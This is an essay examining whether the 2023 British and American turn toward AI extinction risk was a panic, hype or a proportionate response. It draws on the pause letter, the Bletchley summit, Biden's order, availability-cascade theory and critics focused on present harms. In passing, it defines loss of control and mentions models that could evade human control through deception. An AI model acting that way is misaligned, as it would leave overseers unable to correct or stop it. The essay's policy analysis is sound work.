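# Was the 2023 government turn toward AI extinction risk an overreaction?

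## What governments did in 2023, and what would make it an overreaction

In 2023 the British and American governments began to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of catastrophe. Britain created a state body to test the most capable AI models and hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the United States, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring the developers of very large models to report to the government. Critics have called this response a panic, a product of company hype, or a gift to the leading firms. Its defenders reply that the danger was real and that officials noticed it late.

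### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that picks up statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to write replies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Training is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from data, before anyone uses it. If the laboratories could not agree on a pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose one. A week later, Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies. The total eventually passed 31,000, but no government imposed the pause.

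On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that heads of government would later quote. The signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Several politicians also signed, including Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. The organisers noted in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leader from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

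The signatories asked for no particular measure, which made the sentence easy to sign and easy for politicians to quote. The same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in its headline for *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

Senate committees held hearings on AI in 2023, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged Congress to act, according to *High Anx-AI-ety*, a sceptical review of the year from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but Congress passed no national rules. In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including promises to report vulnerabilities in their models and to keep the models secure from people who might misuse them. Vice President Kamala Harris (2023) later described these commitments as a minimum in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.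 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that would give the government its own experts in evaluating AI.

Governments made most of the formal decisions within eight days. On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute, a state body that would test advanced models. Biden signed his order on 30 October. On 1 November, during the Bletchley Park summit, Harris was at the US embassy in London, where she announced an American institute with a similar purpose.

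The summit was small, with just over a hundred participants according to Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He attended the first day and wrote the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* within days of the event. Harris attended, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister from China, which Sunak had invited over some objections. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were also there, along with a strong delegation from Meta that took a far more optimistic view of the technology. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that created no binding duties. Ministers also told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

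### Who spoke of extinction

Von der Leyen was early among leaders in citing extinction risk. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September, von der Leyen (2023) read out the May statement in full and used it to argue for an international panel of experts like the one that advises governments on climate change. Sunak (2023) quoted the same sentence at the Royal Society in October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, but added qualifications. He said that losing control of AI was among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that people need not lose sleep over it, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He gave two reasons for acting anyway: the consequences would be very serious if the risk did materialise, and the developers themselves were warning about it. Martin recalled that one British newspaper ran a headline in which Sunak told people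 not to be alarmist while admitting that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war.

Harris preferred the word "existential" and applied it to cyberattacks and to biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She then deliberately broadened it, asking whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She wanted "AI safety" to cover the full range of threats, from those facing humanity to those facing one person.

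The word "extinction" does not appear in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with fraud, discrimination, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Both leaders who said "extinction" were quoting other people, and governments chose milder terms when they drafted a text together. This weakens any claim that fear of human extinction directly led to the measures. That fear may still have set the agenda, since it could have influenced who was invited and what they discussed without appearing in the final text.

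### The terms

Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently destroys its ability to shape its own future. Catastrophic risk also includes mass-casualty or comparable harm short of extinction. A biological weapon that kills millions, Harris's example, would be a catastrophe but probably would not cause extinction by itself. The difference matters because a person can be certain that AI will never wipe out humanity and still worry about a terrorist who gets competent laboratory advice from a chatbot. Loss of control, the danger Sunak placed at the extreme, means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It could end in extinction or in something much less severe.

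A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as newer ones surpass it. The governments at Bletchley similarly defined the frontier as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and they included some narrower systems with dangerous abilities.

A law needs a firm criterion, and in 2023 American officials chose a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Biden's executive order set it at 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. A data centre that just met the order's separate hardware threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need about twelve days at full speed to perform that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set the compute threshold a thousand times lower.

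A company can work out its compute from its hardware and the length of the training run, so the threshold is easy to apply, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Biden's officials seem to have known this. They treated the number as provisional and defined the models that worried them by capability: models that could help non-experts make weapons, automate serious cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. President Donald Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, goes further in that direction by having the director of the National Security Agency decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

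### What would count as an overreaction

A government overreacts when the costs of its response are out of proportion to the risk as people could reasonably judge it at the time. As a rough test, a measure is worth having if it costs less than the damage a disaster would do multiplied by how much the measure lowers the probability of that disaster. For illustration, if a disaster would do £1 trillion of damage, Britain's £100 million taskforce would repay its cost if it lowered the probability of that disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

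The calculation depends on how much of the risk the measure removes. A government that responds to a real danger with a measure that does nothing about it has wasted its money, just as if the danger were imaginary. The calculation is also unreliable when the loss, L, is enormous. If L is the whole human future, almost any expense is justified as long as we assume the measure helps a little. Sceptics can fairly object that nobody in 2023 could tell a reduction of one in ten thousand from no reduction at all. The disagreement is often about what officials should do when the decision depends on a number nobody has.

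The words "at the time" are there because a good decision can turn out badly, or the reverse. A householder who insures against fire and never has one did not waste the premium. Likewise, humanity's survival since 2023 is very weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. A forecaster who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent over the century would have expected the first three years to be quiet, and the organisers of the May statement were warning about future systems. Defenders might add that precautions helped to keep things quiet, but the American case gives them only limited support, since Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the Congressional Research Service, dates its rescission to 20 January 2025.

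Later events can still show who in 2023 reasoned well about the pace of AI, and whether officials overlooked evidence they already had. But nobody would be left to record an extinction, so any evidence for that danger has to come from smaller events that resemble its early stages, and people will disagree about how close the resemblance is.

Officials could know only so much about AI in 2023, as Sunak acknowledged. Only the companies were testing their models, and even they did not always understand what those models might become capable of. That uncertainty made a good case for measures that mainly gather information, because a government can expand or close a testing body once it knows more. Sunak made a similar argument when he declined to "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. A moratorium like the one the Future of Life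 Institute requested would have needed much stronger evidence, because its downsides would have been immediate.

Officials who face an uncertain warning can raise a false alarm by acting on a danger that does not exist, or miss a danger by ignoring one that does. With the same evidence, a government can make one mistake less often only by making the other more often. The sensible balance depends on how much harm each would do. If a missed danger would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is the better bet whenever the danger is more likely than one in a hundred. Sunak's case for taking an unlikely risk seriously follows this reasoning. *High Anx-AI-ety* argues instead that the catastrophes are highly unlikely and that a false alarm would do a lot of harm, because rules could block useful applications and hamper open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use.

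Martin drew examples of both mistakes from his own field. The engineers who built the early internet did not imagine that people would exploit it to do serious harm, and nobody held a summit like Bletchley to consider the risk. Later, governments spent years warning of a "Cyber 9/11", which he said they did "in good faith but quite wrongly". He thinks their focus on this threat, which proved close to non-existent, helped divert attention from ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. He bases this on his experience and gives no figures, and the parallel with AI holds only if concern for extreme risks takes time and money away from other risks. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued in the center's press release that governments needed to deal with both immediate harms and the threat to human existence.

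Public argument about 2023 tends to mix up three questions: whether the risk was real, whether officials acted for good reasons, and whether the measures were proportionate. Answering one does not answer the others. The people who warned of a "Cyber 9/11" were sincere, and the policy was still poor. Self-interest can also lead to good policy. A large drug company may lobby for compulsory safety trials because it knows that smaller rivals cannot afford them, and the trials will still keep dangerous medicines off the market. Sunak was open about his mixed motives, telling his audience that leadership in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. Those motives do not settle whether someone other than the developers ought to have been testing the models.

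The developers' motives matter to the evidence in one respect, because Sunak cited their warnings as a reason to act, and a warning deserves less trust if the speaker gains from it. Whether the developers gained is disputed. Saying that their product may be dangerous could advertise its power or prompt a regulator to shut it down, and in 2023 nobody could be sure which effect would be stronger.

People have taken four positions on the episode. Some call it a panic and say that vivid stories and constant repetition made a remote possibility look urgent, and that officials responded to the mood. Others call it hype and say that talk of extinction made the companies' products look impressive and drew attention from harms AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. A third group calls it regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms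 they are meant to govern, and says the leading companies encouraged rules that would burden their smaller rivals most. A fourth group calls the response late and says that the danger was serious, that credible experts had described it, and that governments took modest steps they should have taken earlier.

These positions overlap more than their supporters usually admit. Someone can believe both that the danger is real and that large companies exploited it. The panic and hype explanations do differ on whether the people raising the alarm were sincere. Martin thought the existential threat was probably remote, saw a need to guard against capture by the technology giants, and considered the summit "a very good idea".

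## The case that it was a panic

People who call the 2023 turn a panic claim that ordinary habits of judgement made a remote danger look close, and that officials acted on the resulting alarm. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone having lied. It draws on psychology and legal theory that predate ChatGPT by decades.

### How a vivid event becomes a law

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment they asked whether English text contains more words that begin with K or that have K as the third letter. Most people chose the words that begin with K, which are easier to recall but rarer. The shortcut usually works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. It fails when something other than frequency makes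 an example memorable, such as a news report or a film.

A related error is neglect of probability, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about. When an outcome frightens people enough, they tend to think about how bad it would be and stop asking how likely it is. If they make this mistake about any outcome, they are likely to make it about extinction.

Neither error explains why a whole country worries about the same thing at the same time. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes an explanation, the availability cascade, in which repetition makes a risk seem ever more plausible. It usually starts with a striking event. People who know little about the risk adopt the beliefs of others who seem to know more, which is sensible for each of them but can leave thousands relying on the same thin evidence. Others hide their doubts because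 they want approval or fear blame. As they fall silent, the remaining doubters meet fewer people who agree with them and begin to wonder what they have missed. Activists, companies and officials can deliberately feed the process. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs and think that many, perhaps most, believe what they say.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old canal where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976, and the local press began to report residents' fears. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens in basements but judged that they posed no threat. The press coverage continued, and after reading it that June, a resident named Lois Gibbs went door to door with a petition. She later took coffins to the state capitol to stay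 in the news. By August the state's health commissioner and President Jimmy Carter had both declared emergencies, and the governor, who was in a close election, had promised to move 239 families. Scientists who urged caution risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In 1982 the EPA took 6,000 samples from the area and elsewhere and found no evidence of contamination at Love Canal, but by 1994 Superfund had allocated $13.6 billion.

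Two points here matter for AI. The agency was already drafting a law on waste dumps before the publicity began, so the cascade did not create the government's interest, although it was crucial to passing the law. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by forcing people to pay attention to a serious problem they have ignored.

### The charge applied to 2023

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) gives a similar account of 2023. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, had earlier defined a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. When ChatGPT appeared, journalists wrote mostly about copyright and students cheating. The turning point came in February 2023, when the New York Times published the columnist Kevin Roose's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot and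 put parts of it on the front page. The open letters followed in the spring, and in June Time magazine promoted its cover story with the words "The end of humanity".

Some of the people they quote fit the role of availability entrepreneur. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI-risk non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in Time that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He later said he had expected nobody to listen and "doubled down" when people did. Funding also helped, since the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into training and supporting people to work on the problem. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that such warnings spread partly for a commercial reason, because a frightening story draws a larger audience than a happy one.

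The best evidence for a cascade comes from people who signed the March letter asking for a pause. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues report that most did not expect the apocalypse described in parts of the letter. One disagreed with almost every line, and another had not read the whole letter. Counting signatures would therefore overestimate how many experts feared extinction. However, the interviews do not cover the May statement, which was a single sentence about extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could have signed it without taking that risk seriously.

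Critics were calling the reaction to AI a panic as early as 1 May 2023, when Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, asked policymakers to hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or music, until the hysteria had passed. Daniel Castro directs the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. According to ITIF's press release for the report, *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), the public was near the top of a "tech panic cycle" that has recurred since the printing press, in which fears about a technology rise, peak and then decline as people become familiar with it. ITIF's copy of the report gives examples from music, including fears that records would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry.

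After the Bletchley Park summit, Castro's *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* accused governments of making a speculative belief respectable. He thought the United States should have used the meeting to win support for its own testing standards, and feared that politicians would stop funding a technology they associated with catastrophe. He noted that leaders had held no comparable summit on using AI to improve health or education, and said they found it easier to picture machines destroying humanity than feeding the poor. In effect, he was arguing that leaders overestimated the risk because it was easy to imagine.

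But Castro read the official texts loosely. The declaration never mentions extinction, and Harris, whom he faulted for omitting Sunak's caveats, had also used "existential" for far smaller harms. An article on ConservativeHome, a British political site, made a similar complaint that the summit had preferred science fiction to real concerns, though it accepted that AI might help someone create a biological weapon.

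### The president and the film

One anecdote seems to show the availability heuristic at work in the White House. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, described Biden watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

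The story grew as others retold it. Two days later Fortune wrote that the film's villain had helped inspire the executive order. The A.V. Club, an entertainment site, went further that week with the headline *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*. Reed had not suggested this, and the dates do not fit. The film opened in July 2023, but in June Biden was already telling civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to discuss AI with him.

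Boak and O'Brien mention the film in only a few lines of a much longer account. Biden's cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, as did his science advisers, and he questioned technology executives and their critics at several gatherings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. He also believed the government had acted too late on social media. He seems to have worried mainly about fraud and fakery, which is why he prioritized labelling AI-generated content.

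The heuristic applies equally to the film and the voice-cloning demonstration, because both make a danger easy to picture. But unlike the fictional film, the demonstration showed Biden something that software could already do. To prove that Biden panicked, a critic has to show that he relied on fiction where evidence was lacking, and Reed's remark is too slight to show that.

### Probabilities without a method

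The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. They say a government must be able to justify its policies to the people those policies burden, and that it cannot do so with a guess.

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the records of comparable drivers. Human extinction through AI has no such class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of one. A good theory can sometimes take the place of past cases. Nobody has observed the largest asteroid impacts, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones and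 can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no comparable model exists. That leaves personal judgement, which critics have called "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and people with strong forecasting records on other subjects spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

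Track records are little help in choosing between forecasters of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. They compare the two using the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the gap between each forecast and what happened. By their calculation, if the two answered different questions, they would need to make about a trillion forecasts before the better one had a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both alike and the number would fall to roughly 80,000, which is still far more than any forecaster could answer on rare events.

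Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and within the AI safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. The logarithmic score, a measure of forecasting accuracy, imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to round up.

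These points undermine the case for costly rules, but they do not show that the risk is small. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, replied there that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can confidently call restrictions unnecessary either. He was willing to accept policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including very low ones. A government still has to guess how large the danger is, because leaving AI alone is sensible only if the danger is small enough.

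The argument also applies poorly to 2023, since neither the May statement nor Sunak's case for acting relied on a numerical estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give restrictions on publishing open models as an example of a policy that needs a better justification. A state body that tests models places a much smaller burden on the people it affects.

### What a panic should look like

If 2023 was a panic, we would expect attention to have jumped after vivid events, doubters to have gone quiet, and concern to have then faded once nothing new happened. Throughout, we would expect people to have ignored how often similar fears had come true in the past.

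Attention did jump, as the timeline by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues shows, but we should expect a surge of interest after GPT-4 whether people were panicking or changing their minds because of evidence. Love Canal's residents were reacting to smells, rumours and newspaper stories about a hazard they could not measure, whereas the public in 2023 was reacting partly to products that anyone could try and that did things earlier software could not.

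The doubters kept speaking publicly. Sunak acknowledged them in his speech, and Meta's optimists attended the summit. At Love Canal, by contrast, people who questioned the data faced fierce criticism. The governor of New York also had residents screaming at him in an election year, while the organised pressure that Boak and O'Brien describe came from labour and civil rights groups, who wanted Biden to deal with harms that AI was already causing.

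In *AI hysteria is out of control*, published in October 2023, the critic Norman Lewis blamed AI researchers and entrepreneurs rather than the public, saying they made the most outlandish claims and passed their fears on to ministers. This is a better hypothesis than mass panic. Kuran and Sunstein allow for local cascades inside a group of activists, and a community whose members show loyalty by giving high estimates of doom would be a likely place for one. But the cascade would have to have started before the press coverage of 2023, because the median AI expert already put the risk at 3 per cent in the forecasting tournament of late 2022, before GPT-4, the Bing conversation or either open letter.

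In an excerpt republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2024), proponents of the tech panic cycle predict that concern will fade as alarmists turn to a newer technology and everyone else forgets. Kuran and Sunstein are less definite, and say that a mistaken belief may last indefinitely, as fear of waste dumps did. Governments did lose interest in 2025, but the alarm returned in 2026. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called the new wave absurd and pointed to earlier false alarms, including the belief of some OpenAI researchers in 2019 that GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of GPT-4, was too dangerous to release. He may be right about GPT-2. But if critics count rising, fading, lasting and returning concern all as signs of panic, no pattern of attention could be evidence against them.

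The critics contradict one another on base rates. Grady and Castro treat AI as the latest in a long series of feared technologies, including the phonograph and the printing press, and infer that the fears will come to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that no series of past events provides any evidence about extinction from AI. If they are right, Grady and Castro cannot use their series to dismiss that risk. The series also includes only technologies whose critics turned out to be wrong, and adding asbestos and leaded petrol would make the record less reassuring.

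Official work on AI from before ChatGPT counts against the simplest version of the charge. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the need to regulate AI was not new. The European Union had been working on its AI law for more than two years when Biden signed his order, so it must have started at least a year before ChatGPT appeared. In the Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, the writer remembers a technologist who planned to warn the newly elected Donald Trump about AI and human survival, and says the Trump and Biden administrations were both alert to the issue. But that is one person's recollection, and the European law was aimed at the riskiest uses of AI, not at extinction. The comparison with Superfund holds up fairly well, since officials were interested in the subject before the publicity, which probably affected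 how fast they moved and which dangers they put first.

### Why a vivid trigger does not settle the matter

Proving that a cascade occurred would not show whether the belief it spread was true. A woman who buys a smoke alarm after watching her neighbour's house burn is responding to a vivid event, but she is still right to buy it. Whether she overreacted depends on how often houses burn and what the alarm cost, not on how she came to think about fires.

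The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls availability cascades the most important idea he has met in 20 years, concedes in *Availability Cascades* that the presence, absence or size of a cascade is no guide to the importance of its subject. Kuran and Sunstein warn that the same process can also suppress concern about serious dangers. They imagine a world in which global warming is a grave problem, but people who privately believe this keep quiet because anyone who says so is treated as a fanatic. The pause letter made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI, so it may have led some people to voice sincere worries as well as creating exaggerated ones.

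Kuran and Sunstein's remedies also pose a problem for the critics. To guard against bad cascades, they recommend peer review, cost-benefit analysis, officials partly insulated from public pressure, and better scientific information about risks. An institute that tests models and an international report on the science look more like those remedies than like the hasty spending that followed Love Canal, though neither provides a cost-benefit analysis.

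### Y2K and quiet outcomes

People on both sides of arguments about panic often cite the millennium bug, or Y2K. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900, and in the late 1990s engineers warned of failures in banking and other essential services. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Few serious failures occurred when 2000 arrived, and many people concluded that the warnings had been hysterical. That conclusion does not follow, because the repairs may have prevented the failures.

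People could at least investigate the Y2K threat. Programmers could prove the fault was real by setting a test machine's clock forward and watching the software fail. Critics of the spending could point to places that had done less and also had little trouble, and defenders could answer that those places benefited from repairs others had made to shared software. Neither check works for extinction from AI. Nobody can set a clock forward to see what future AI will do, and no unprepared country can serve as a comparison if the harm falls on everyone.

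The comparison therefore helps defenders of the 2023 measures rebut one bad argument, but it cannot show that the measures prevented anything. Y2K also had a known cause, a fixed date and a repair that engineers understood. Michelle Donelan, the British minister who gave the opening remarks at Bletchley Park, chose a different precedent, the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, and Castro criticised her for it. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible after scientists had measured the hole. In 2023 nobody had a comparable measurement of the danger from AI, which is a reason to fund ways to measure it before doing anything more drastic.

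### Bostrom's worry about overshooting

Some people who take extinction seriously also worry about excessive fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set out the danger in 2014, told UnHerd in 2023 that attention to the risk was welcome and long overdue but might now go too far. He reasoned that if attitudes kept changing for several more years as they had in the previous one, the result would be close to a permanent ban on AI. He compared public fear to a wrecking ball that nobody can control precisely. He thinks a really good future requires advanced AI, and that without it humanity might die out in some other way, perhaps through engineered biology.

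Admirers of AI presented this as a conversion. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, which quotes the interview at length, shows that Bostrom agreed, when asked, that he regretted his focus on risk. But he also called an overshoot unlikely and said that the best level of concern was still slightly higher than the existing one. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe, but replied that too weak a response was much more likely and would be much worse.

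Bostrom's argument avoids the main weakness of the panic charge because it does not require the fear to be mistaken. A government can respond too strongly to a real danger. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) makes the general point that every precaution creates its own hazards, and that people tend to guard against the most salient one. With AI, for example, a rogue machine is much easier to picture than a medicine that nobody discovers because research stopped.

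Bostrom based his forecast on one year's trend, which did not last. By 2025, governments had turned away from the subject. In September 2026, during the new wave of alarm, he worried again that the pendulum would swing too far, according to a Hindustan Times columnist who did not give Bostrom's reasons. Officials would find the warning hard to act on in either year, because Bostrom wants concern to reach the right level and stop there but has not explained how anyone would recognise that level. In 2023, he thought that governments and the public had not yet reached it.

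## The case that it was hype that drew attention from present harms

Bostrom worried that fear might stop a technology he wanted. Another group of critics has nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction enriched the AI companies and drew ministers' attention away from people AI was already hurting. Many of these critics are researchers and campaigners who want stricter regulation, so they agree with Grady and Castro about little except that the alarm was exaggerated.

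Critics make two claims, and a person could accept either and reject the other. The first is that AI companies advertise their products by warning that the products could end the world, since the warning implies that they are very powerful. The second is that governments that listen to these warnings neglect discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and copyright.

### Danger as an advertisement

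Brian Merchant's Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published while the pause letter was still in the news, argued that fear of AI works as advertising for it. OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers, he wrote, when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises" (reprinted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*). Nature's editors applied the same reasoning to investors and regulators that summer, writing that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quotes and criticises that line in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

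AI executives have volunteered that their products might destroy civilisation, whereas nuclear firms played down the risk of catastrophe. The heads of several American cigarette companies, meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, likewise decided to answer the evidence about smoking by asking for more research. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, explains the AI executives' warnings as self-interest. In early 2023, he writes, politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and laws on those subjects threatened profits. He argues that talk of future dangers made the present ones look small and let the companies pose as the only people able to control their inventions. He adds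 that none of the executives who signed the pause letter then paused.

The contrast with tobacco is real, but another explanation is that some of these executives believed what they were saying. Kayser-Bril cites no document or witness to show a plan, and he thinks the companies more likely noticed that the story was working than agreed on it in secret. A sales motive also fits poorly with who gave the warnings. Hinton left Google so that he could criticise the technology freely, and Meta, which had its own models to promote, did not sign the May statement. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting officials to safety risks. A company that wanted the world to hear about its dangers would have had little reason to do that, unless it wanted to be the only one describing them.

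Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than the warnings that followed it. None of these critics separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

A more modest version of the claim survives these objections. A sincere warning can still help sell the product, just as a doctor's honest remark that a drug is dangerously strong may attract some buyers. This version doesn't require that anyone lied, and it gives us no reason to disbelieve the warning.

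### The harms already happening

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell (who had overseen research on ethical AI at Google) and their co-authors quickly objected in a statement published by Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They endorsed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify machine-made media, but rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds" as fearmongering and hype. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, in which companies exploited workers, took other people's data on a huge scale, filled the world with synthetic media and concentrated power in a few hands. They blamed this neglect on longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future.

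They also argued that people who imagine AI as a mind that might turn on its makers start to blame the software, when its builders are responsible. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products generate. Mitchell put the moral objection more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

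Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American that August. They listed some of those harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan took a milder line in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the May statement appeared. They accepted that AI might one day wipe out humanity and that extreme risks deserved a place in the discussion, but denied that this risk was a global priority. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody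 could foresee, they thought the more urgent harms should come first.

This leaves out a signatory who expects the danger in ten years and thinks preparing for it will take nearly as long. Lazar and his colleagues make a stronger point about misuse. They say a rogue human with AI's help will probably be able to do anything a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. That is a reason to worry about AI-assisted weapons before rogue AI. It also supports some of what governments did in 2023, since the new safety institutes could check whether models help people build weapons.

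In October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners wrote to Sunak to criticise it. They included Amnesty International and the trade union federations of Britain and the United States. Adam Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter for the campaign group Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted officials to consider people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, people living under biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing, and the artists and small businesses that large technology companies were squeezing out. They argued that dealing with these problems would lay the foundations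 for managing future ones.

One of the coordinators, Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, pointed out that British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. In *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, published as the summit opened, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 asked the government to roll back its mass surveillance systems. Both complaints suggest that governments, like companies, may be more comfortable discussing hypothetical AI systems than their own conduct.

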